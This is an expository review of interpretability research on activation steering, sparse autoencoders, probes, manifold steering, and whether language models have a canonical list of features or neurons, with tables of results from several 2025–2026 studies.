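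The method also worked in two dimensions. When the model read a long random walk on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Steering is supposed to provide this kind of separate control, although here the coordinates have no fixed directions because the sheet is curved.

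The comparison is limited evidence against ordinary steering. Both paths start and end at the same points, so they turn Monday into Thursday equally well and differ only in between. The researchers also replaced the activation with points on a path, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector to whatever activation the input produces. They therefore did not test errors like those in the weekday table above, where one vector has different effects on different starting days.

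### Changing a mean without changing the spread

An intermediate value is useful when the concept is a quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the mean varied and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations lay on a curve.

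The researchers took activations for a mean of 300 and steered them halfway towards those for a mean of 700. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, the predicted mean reached 500, but the predictions spread out much too widely. When they steered along the curve, the spread stayed close to 100. The straight vector therefore changed both the mean and the spread, although its training examples differed only in the mean. Curvature caused this side effect, but a correlated concept can cause the same one.

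Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to recognise nine means between 300 and 700. Steering along the difference between the probes for the two extremes did no better, because it also widened the predictions. Moving smoothly from one probe to the next preserved the spread, but only for means between 300 and 500.

The model can also make wide predictions without steering. When the numbers in a prompt switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became broader and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So ordinary text can also take the model off the curve of constant spread. Steering along the curve is better for changing the mean alone, but it does not reproduce how the model changes its own estimate.

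### Basins and the choice of strength

The right strength is hard to find partly because later layers can undo a small push. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They passed circles of equal-length activations through several layers and recorded how fast the output changed with the angle. Where it changes slowly, the layers bring neighbouring activations closer together, and the researchers call such a region a basin. Where it changes quickly, the layers push neighbouring activations apart, which creates a barrier between basins.

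Two activations from real text usually lay in separate basins, while two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared one. In all the models tested, the height of the barrier between two activations distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of at least 0.938.

If each behaviour has its own basin, weak steering should have little effect, and stronger steering should change the behaviour abruptly once the activation crosses a barrier. The average effect over many inputs can still rise smoothly, because each input crosses at a different strength. Basins may also explain some of the jumps between weekdays, since Gupta and colleagues saw uneven changes even when they moved an early-layer activation around the circle itself.

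Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for refusals and one for compliance. Pushing only the first token of the answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. The later tokens mostly fell in the refusal basin without further steering.

They measured the practical benefit by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the average activation on Chinese Wikipedia minus the average on English Wikipedia. They compared adding the vector at its natural length, at one tuned strength for all tokens, and at an adaptive strength that moved each activation to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. The last row of the table uses the best strength for each token, chosen after seeing the result. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

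| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Web pages: Chinese | Web pages: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural length | 59% | 17% | 59% | 19% |
| Tuned once | 68% | 11% | 75% | 8% |
| Adaptive | 69% | 11% | 78% | 7% |
| Best possible | 79% | 4% | 82% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning the vector's strength. The adaptive method added one percentage point of Chinese tokens on Wikipedia and three on web pages. This is evidence that basins affect steering, but also that a plain vector at a suitable strength works almost as well. Steering at the best possible strengths uses the same direction, so much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of strength rather than from the vector being straight.

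### What manifold steering needs

To fit a curve, a researcher has to know the possible values of a concept and their order, and needs examples of each. This is easy for months or ages but much harder for refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, which Wurgaft and colleagues list as open cases. In their experiments, the values were also the words the model had to predict, so the researchers could fit the curve of outputs directly. A sycophantic answer can take many forms and extends over many tokens, and nobody knows whether degrees of sycophancy lie on a curve.

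Many uses of steering need no intermediate values. Making a model answer in Chinese or refuse a request only requires reaching the other state, and a straight vector can do this if it ends in the right place, even if the activations along the way would be unnatural. Manifold steering also doesn't by itself remove the effect of correlations in the training examples. If older people in the examples tend to be richer, the average activation for each age also reflects wealth, so steering along a curve through these averages will change both age and wealth.

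## One controlled test of all three methods

Most of the experiments described so far test one method, often on one concept at a time, so they can't show whether steering with a latent that detects a concept well changes only that concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares probes, sparse autoencoders and steering on a single set of sentences in which several concepts are known.

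### Sentences with four known labels

The sentences come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which starts from a symbol for a whole sentence and repeatedly replaces symbols with words or other symbols, choosing among the options with fixed probabilities. Because the researchers write the rules, they know each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The elegant theory was praised by the physicist" would be a passive, past, positive science sentence. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set had 1,007.

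Mueller and colleagues made two concepts correlated by adding training sentences that were both positive and about science. They varied the correlation from 0 to 1 but left the test sentences uncorrelated. A probe or latent that mixes the two concepts therefore does worse on the test, although it would not on data like its training set. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, stayed fixed, so the correlation could affect what the probes and autoencoders learned but not how the models represent the concepts.

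The probes were logistic regressions, one for each value of each concept, trained on activations from the middle layer. The autoencoders on the same layer included ReLU, TopK and SpaDE designs. A fourth design, the sparse shift autoencoder, used the final layer and trained on the difference between the activations of two sentences. A theoretical result guarantees that this design can identify concepts if only a few of them change between the two sentences.

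### One latent for each concept

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single latents match the known concepts. For each concept value, such as "science", the researchers found the latent whose activation correlated most with the label in the training data. They then measured the correlation on the test sentences:

MCC = the average, over all concepts, of the correlation between a concept and its chosen latent

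For probes, the probe's output takes the place of the latent.

Probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of 0.9, usually by a wide margin. The scores of probes and SpaDE stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell, with probes falling sharply from a correlation of 0.9 onward. The earlier formula for leakage predicts this pattern at low noise. With a noise variance of 0.01, it gives a leak below 0.01 at a correlation of 0.5, about 0.05 at 0.9 and 0.33 at 0.99. The results were similar when Mueller and colleagues correlated the past tense with the passive voice instead.

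Sparse shift autoencoders kept a steady MCC even at a correlation of 1, but they may not have separated the two concepts, because a latent that merges them can also have a fairly high MCC. If A and B are independent in the test data and have equal variance, a latent equal to A + B has a correlation of 0.71 with each, and it can count as the match for both.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) examined such weaknesses systematically. When the concepts in the test data were strongly correlated, the MCC reached 0.97 for representations that mixed them. It also rose when there were many latents and few samples, even if the latents were random. Mueller and colleagues largely avoided both problems by testing on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated and using separate data to choose the latents.

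### One concept across many latents

To find out why the autoencoders scored lower than probes, the researchers measured disentanglement and completeness. Disentanglement is high if each latent helps to predict only one concept, and completeness is high if each concept depends on only one latent. Both start from classifiers that predict the concepts from all the latents, and from the importance of each latent to each prediction. For latent i, disentanglement is

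Dᵢ = 1 + the sum, over all concepts j, of pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the share of latent i's importance that goes to concept j. The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. With four concepts, a latent that matters for only one scores 1, a latent that matters equally for two scores 0.5, and a latent that matters equally for all four scores 0. Completeness uses the same formula for each concept, with shares taken over latents.

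All the autoencoders had high disentanglement (most latents tracked at most one concept) but low completeness (each concept was spread over many latents). Classifiers using all the latents recovered the concepts almost perfectly, so the autoencoders had not lost the information. For most designs, a probe on about ten latents did nearly as well as one on the whole activation, but probes on the ReLU autoencoders were still improving at 50 latents.

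The MCC exaggerates the advantage of probes, because a probe can use the whole activation but an autoencoder can use only one latent per concept. Low completeness may not be a fault either. If a model has separate features for physics and biology, a good dictionary should not have a single latent for science.

### Steering one latent at a time

From these results, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. They thought that if it failed, it would be because one latent was too weak to change its concept. To test this, they set the chosen latent for each concept value to five times its highest value in the training data. They then measured the effects on all the concepts using new final-layer probes trained on uncorrelated sentences. They steered only with latents, not with probe weights or differences in means.

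Let Sᵢⱼ be the size of the change in the log-odds of concept value j when the latent for value i is steered. The two scores are

selectivity of latent i = Sᵢᵢ / the sum of Sᵢⱼ over all values j of the other concepts

independence of concept i = Sᵢᵢ / the sum of Sⱼᵢ over the same values j

Selectivity is high if a latent changes only its own concept, and independence is high if no other latent changes that concept. Neither score has an upper limit. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the intended effect is about twice the average side effect, but the side effects add up to four times the intended effect because they are spread over seven to nine values of other concepts. A latent that changed every value equally would score 0.11 to 0.14.

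The table gives the mean scores.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
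| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Steering raised the intended concepts but also changed many unrelated ones. In every row, the average side effects add up to more than the intended effect. The best single latents did better, with selectivity up to 1.29.

Correlation in the autoencoders' training data was not the main cause of the side effects. Selectivity was already low at a correlation of 0.1, and in four of the six comparisons it was higher at 0.9. They could instead come from how the models themselves represent the concepts, or from later layers that combine the concepts.

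Poor training may account for the ReLU results. About 40% to 50% of the latents in the ReLU autoencoders were active on a typical input, compared with 2.4% or less in the TopK ones. Plascencia's autoencoders had the same problem.

Another possible cause is the choice of latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that latents that detect a concept in the input rarely promote it in the output. For example, one latent was active on the word "primary", but strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated their test with latents chosen by estimated effect on the final-layer probes. The effects became larger, but selectivity fell slightly. Choosing latents for their effect on the output is not enough to make steering selective, because a latent can strongly affect other concepts as well as its own.

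### Effects that add up but are not separate

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once. They call two latents disjoint if the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects:

change from steering both = change from steering i alone + change from steering j alone

This prediction was almost perfect, with an R² of at least 0.98 for every autoencoder, model and concept they reported, even when selectivity was poor. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose that the latent for science has the decoder direction (1, 0) and the latent for positive sentiment has (0, 1). Adding (x, y) to the activation has these effects after the later layers:

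change in the log-odds of science = 2x + y

change in the log-odds of positive sentiment = 1.5x + 2y

| Latents steered | Change for science | Change for positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | 1.5 |
| Positive sentiment | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 3.5 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, and the directions are perpendicular, so the latents are geometrically independent. But steering towards science also makes the text more positive, so they are not causally independent. That side effect would disappear only if the 1.5 in the second formula were zero. Additivity rules out only an interaction, such as an xy term.

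Mueller and colleagues correctly conclude that testing whether two features interact cannot replace measuring their effects on the output. But they also take additivity to mean that the latents operate in separate subspaces, which does not follow. Two latents with the same direction would also pass the test, because adding a vector twice to the input of a linear function doubles the effect.

For the sparse shift autoencoders, additivity is true by construction, because steering adds a vector to the final layer and the probe is a linear function of that layer. For the other designs, the model's later layers come between the steering and the probe, so the result shows that those layers respond almost linearly to pairs of changes. However, R² mainly reflects the largest effects and could hide small interactions.

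Additivity could help reduce side effects. In the example, adding the science direction and subtracting 0.75 times the positive direction raises science by 1.25 and leaves sentiment unchanged. Mueller and colleagues did not test such corrections. To make them, a researcher would need to measure how steering affects every concept worth protecting, and those effects would have to grow in proportion to steering strength.

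### Limits of the experiment

Setting a latent to five times its highest value produces activations that ordinary text would not. The final-layer probes were accurate on ordinary sentences and at chance on concepts other than their own, but they may not classify such unusual activations correctly. Some of the side effects might be smaller at normal strengths, or might change a probe's output without changing the generated text.

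Probes can also miss side effects of steering. In an experiment in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), steering had to change one concept while preserving another variable. A classifier recognised the new concept every time, however closely the concept and the variable were related. But as they became more closely related, the error measured against the known correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206.

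A few samples suggest that the changes affect the text Gemma generates. When the researchers steered the model towards science, a story beginning "Once upon a time" became one about a girl with a congenital heart defect. When they steered with an autoencoder trained on completely correlated data, the girl was also "brave". These are selected examples, and the paper does not measure side effects in generated text.

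The test covers only four concepts, all categorical, in artificial sentences and two small models. It can show that accurate detection does not guarantee selective steering, but not how often steering fails in larger models or on ordinary text, or what happens with continuous concepts.

### Known features in a simple task

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) obtained a more favourable result for autoencoders. They used a task that earlier researchers had traced inside GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The relevant attributes are the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

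The researchers used these labels to build a supervised dictionary. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation on sentences where this is true minus the average over all sentences. Each activation is roughly the overall average plus three such vectors. To change the recipient from John to Mary, they subtracted the John vector and added the Mary vector. They counted an edit as accurate if the model predicted the same next word as when they inserted the real activation from the changed sentence.

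For the autoencoders, Makelov and colleagues edited activations by removing one latent and adding another. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an edit could succeed by replacing all of it. For example, a dictionary with a latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in this task, would reconstruct each activation with one latent, so swapping that latent would change all three attributes.

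Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary, although the model could still do the task with their reconstructions. TopK autoencoders came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the researchers chose the best latents for each edit. An autoencoder with decoder directions frozen at random values did much worse. This kind of editing therefore separates trained from random dictionaries better than the single-latent probes that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

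TopK also had the best selectivity in most of Mueller and colleagues' comparisons, so the two studies broadly agree about the autoencoder designs. But Makelov and colleagues' test was easier. Their edits used latent values from real activations rather than values far above the normal range. They also trained the successful autoencoders on sentences from the task and set the TopK ones to use three latents per activation, matching the three attributes. Someone studying a large language model usually doesn't know the relevant attributes or how many are active at once.

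### Five hundred concepts, one at a time

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many more concepts in *AxBench*, and also steered with probe weights and differences in means. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents and tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For detection, they measured AUROC on texts written by language models. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

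| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents. This fits the earlier argument that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

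Two later papers argue that these results are unfair to autoencoders. Arad and colleagues kept only latents that strongly promote related words in the output, and scored 0.546 for steering in one layer of the 9B model, compared with 0.191 in AxBench. However, they scored 0.293 even without this filter, and the filter removes the concepts whose latents steer badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled latents using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each latent. Their scores came close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but stayed below those of prompting. Wrong labels therefore explain part of the autoencoders' poor performance.

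None of these scores measures selectivity, which is whether steering changes only the intended concept. A steering vector for baseball that also made every answer more cheerful would lose no points, as long as the answers stayed fluent and relevant. Detection scores do not measure selectivity either. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, found that AUROC and F1 did not predict how much steering damaged other concepts.

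## Whether a model has one true list of features

A model may have no single true list of features. It could contain many directions that people can interpret and still do much of its computation in some other way. When a latent fails, we could attribute the failure to a wrong label, poor training or an unsuitable encoder, but we would then be assuming that the right features exist and that a better method would find them.

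### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separates claims that researchers often treat as one. The weak claim, which Smith accepts, is that models represent some concepts as directions. The strong claim is that a model computes only with such directions. A further assumption is that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand. If the strong claim and this assumption both hold, a long enough list of features describes everything the model does, and someone could check the model's safety by going through the list. Smith calls this picture the strong feature hypothesis. Finding thousands of interpretable directions supports only the weak claim.

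One problem is that concepts have no natural level of detail. "Dog" could be one feature or several, one for each breed. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each coloured shape, needs only one active latent per object instead of two, so training for sparsity favours it. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one latent for every training input, which would explain nothing.

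The model might also use more properties than can be added together to give its activation. For example, later layers might respond separately to "red", "square" and "red square", where the directions for red and square are perpendicular unit vectors. The reading along the sum of those two directions is 2 for a red square and at most 1 for any other object, so later layers can read all three properties. But the activation for a red square is red plus square, and adding "red square" as a third term would count the object twice. Because a dictionary's active features have to add up to the activation, it must leave out some properties that the model uses.

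Other parts of a calculation may have no meaning in terms of the input. Smith's example is a variable that counts the steps of a loop. It has a clear role in the program, but a researcher probably couldn't work out what it was from the texts on which it was most active.

Smith also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can act on knowledge without storing it anywhere as a separate item. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through later positions gave it a better result, though no part of the program contains that reason. This shows that such systems exist, but not that a language model works this way inside, because AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that runs around a neural network. A related argument is that an "Arabic feature" holds the result of recognising Arabic, so another Arabic feature can't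 explain how the model recognised it.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because its defenders can widen the definition of a feature. When Engels and colleagues found circular features, they allowed a feature to be a small subspace instead of a single direction, but still described activations as a sparse sum of features. It is also unclear what experiment could distinguish a model with no true list of features from one whose list is made up of features people can't understand.

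### Patterns in text and units of computation

A dictionary fitted to activations could find units that the network computes with, or regularities in the data that the activations merely reflect. For example, the circle of months that Prieto and colleagues found in their Wikipedia experiment came from word statistics.

A stricter control is to train sparse autoencoders on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing from text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al.) did this with Pythia language models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the latents received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, and reconstruction quality was also similar.

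A transformer with random weights still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent that fires on the word "Paris". A language model can then accurately describe the text that activates this latent, even though the random network doesn't use the latent to predict anything.

The result shows that readable latents are poor evidence for the strong hypothesis. Interventions provide better evidence. For example, when Engels and colleagues moved a weekday's point on its circle, the model's answer changed. The result doesn't show that trained and random models have the same latents, because an average score counts a latent for one word as much as a latent for an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness separately.

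### Different runs and different sizes

If a model has one list of features, a good method should find the same list every time. Paulo and Belrose trained an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights between runs, and found a 30% overlap between the runs. They concluded that an autoencoder divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a universal list of what the model uses.

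Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some lowered the reconstruction error, so they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others were useful only as replacements for similar latents already there. The researchers then trained a new autoencoder on the decoder directions of an existing one, treating each direction as an activation. This split a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

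Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, large ones contain latents that divide further, and nobody has found a size that avoids both problems. The Einstein result needs some caution, because an autoencoder returns a sparse description of any direction it receives, even one with no real parts. But the result matches the coloured-shapes example, where sparsity favours combinations over their components.

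None of this disproves that a true list exists. The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues had exactly 3,200 true features, and BatchTopK found three of them. A method that fails this badly would give inconsistent results whatever the model contained. Instability is therefore evidence against treating one autoencoder's latents as the model's features, but only weak evidence that the model has no true list.

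### Can training make the lists agree?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the pessimism is premature because suitable training makes autoencoders agree. They compare two dictionaries by pairing each latent in one with a different latent in the other to maximize the total absolute cosine between their decoder directions. Their score is the average absolute cosine over the pairs, which is 1 if the dictionaries are the same up to order, scale and sign.

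The artificial data had 16 random feature directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK autoencoder of matching size and sparsity scored 0.97 against the true features, and a standard ReLU autoencoder scored 0.63. Scores between runs followed the same trend, so agreement between runs was a good guide to recovery of the true features here. However, two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard autoencoder had learned almost nothing about the true directions.

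On activations from a language model, TopK autoencoders scored an average of about 0.80. This is substantial agreement, because chance matches are far weaker in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Matched latents with high scores also tended to receive similar descriptions. But many latents may still match poorly, since the average would also be about 0.80 if 70% of them matched perfectly and the other 30% had a cosine of only 0.33.

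The choice of TopK is in dispute. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable between runs than autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and Nelson and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.61 between TopK runs on their artificial data. Neither result directly contradicts Song and colleagues, because the studies used different data, sizes and measures. Together, the results suggest that no design is consistent in general.

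Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains all of the model's true features. In the example of a parent and a child feature, every well-trained autoencoder could learn the parent and the combined direction but leave out the child.

Another reply is that the runs learn different latents that span the same space. For example, one run might learn the dictionary with four latents at right angles in the plane of the weekday circle. A second run could find the same plane with its latents rotated by any angle, and both would reconstruct the circle equally well. Comparing directions would barely show the difference, because the best matches would have an average cosine of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.71. The difference looks much larger in more dimensions. If 16 latents point both ways along eight perpendicular axes and a second run learns the same arrangement rotated at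 random, a typical latent's best match has a cosine of about 0.65, even though the two sets span exactly the same space.

The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues fit this explanation, because their subspaces matched much more closely than their individual latents. It is unknown how much of the mismatch between ordinary autoencoders has this cause. If most of it does, the stable list would be a list of subspaces or manifolds, and the claim that each feature has one direction would still be false.

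### Why researchers returned to neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to the neurons inside a model's MLPs, which most of the field had given up as units of analysis. In many current language models, a neuron computes

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds h × w to the residual stream. Here x is the MLP's input, and g, u and w are vectors that the model has learned. SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, so the neuron does little unless its gate, g · x, is positive. The sign of u · x then determines whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

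Unlike directions in the residual stream, a model's neurons form a list that is the same for everyone who studies the model, and nobody has to train a dictionary to find it. The non-linear step acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and introduced a method for tracing a model's computation through them.

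The old objection was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. Superposition was the leading explanation, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that it isn't the only one. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each feature changes both neurons, even though the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons.

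### The disputed evidence for superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples. In the best known, from the image network InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and took it as a sign that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, so the circuit is poor evidence of such storage.

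InceptionV1's last layer was another reason for pessimism, since almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car.

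When the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues ran short of dimensions, they packed statistically independent features into overlapping directions. Cammarata's networks instead shared neurons between related things, which is closer to how the toy networks handled features that fire together. The two results are compatible if real concepts are mostly correlated, but then the standard picture of arbitrary packing describes real networks badly.

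Cammarata's evidence has gaps. Changing the architecture shows that a network can be built without messy neurons, but it doesn't show that the original network's neurons were clean. Cammarata also retrained the original design and reports that its least readable neurons had come to respond to neighbouring topics as well. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons in AlexNet, an older image network.

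Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how weak an activation must be before it no longer counts. They also depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization and treats it as one extended job, but someone who wanted separate features for letters and for home improvement would count at least two.

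### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) quantifies these claims for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is a co-author, and the work comes from the same company, Goodfire. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

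They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's strong activations by similar connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, much like the ones on which latents from partly random autoencoders scored well.

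Another test is more convincing because it involves the model's predictions. Switching off a neuron makes these predictions worse. The researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with ones that a language model had simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. We would not expect that from a description that was merely true of the text.

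If the results hold generally, the model would already have its own sparse dictionary, and an autoencoder would be an unnecessary approximation of it. The list of features would also be no longer than the number of neurons, instead of many times longer, as dictionary learning usually assumes.

How sparse this dictionary is depends on whether one measures the share of neurons used or the number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token for a fixed 2.9% rise in loss. Between the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 27 billion parameters, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The larger model therefore needed an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, not far below the 5,376 dimensions of its residual stream. The number also rose in the other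 three families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

Autoencoders typically use between 50 and 200 latents at a time. They also make the model's predictions worse, so these counts are not directly comparable with neuron counts, but most researchers would not call a sum with thousands of terms per layer sparse. The count may rise in larger models simply because they do more on each token, which would not be a sign of disorder. A higher count still makes each prediction laborious to explain neuron by neuron.

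The choice of model matters too. Goodfire left untouched one expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, it found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective.

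### One vector, several occasions

The most favourable figure for neurons comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, one in its Fellows Program. The paper examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

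A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why the two approaches differ. It fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description based on the texts where it fires did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which translates a vector at an intermediate layer into the concepts it represents. The lens uses Jacobians, which record how small changes at one layer affect the model's later activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages these Jacobians over many text positions with equal weight, and that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average.

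Part of the result follows from how neurons work. A neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one vector, w, so it can't add "John" on one occasion and "tractor" on another. But the result also shows that w rarely stands for "John" and "tractor" together, which is informative because superposition in the neurons would lead us to expect such mixtures. The lens could still miss a second concept that has no obvious words, or one that averaging obscures, and the percentage depends on which concepts count as unrelated.

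Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. But facts were spread across neurons, so researchers usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for related concepts. A neuron may therefore have one meaning without being the unit in which the model stores facts.

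Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods. These results don't prove that neurons are the true units, since sparse autoencoders and differences in means can also be used to detect and steer.

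Even if neurons have no superposition, other parts of the model might. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more, since every layer writes to it. Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If Linsefors is right, autoencoders trained on the residual stream still have superposed features to separate, and the evidence from neurons is little help in judging whether those features can be separated.

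### Connections that a perfect list would not explain

Even a perfect list of features would not tell a researcher how the features affect one another. Suppose one unit writes the direction wᵢ to the residual stream and a later unit reads along rⱼ. The direct connection between them has the strength wᵢ · rⱼ, which researchers call a virtual weight. In the example with three evenly spaced spokes, let each earlier unit write one spoke and each later unit read one. The network is supposed to connect unit 1 to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2, and unit 3 to unit 3. The virtual weights are

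| | Reads f₁ | Reads f₂ | Reads f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes f₁ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Writes f₂ | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Writes f₃ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Six of the nine connections exist only because three directions have to share two dimensions. The problem grows with the number of units. With 4,096 random directions on each side and 256 dimensions between them, a typical unwanted weight is about 0.06, but each unit's largest unwanted weight is about 0.23.

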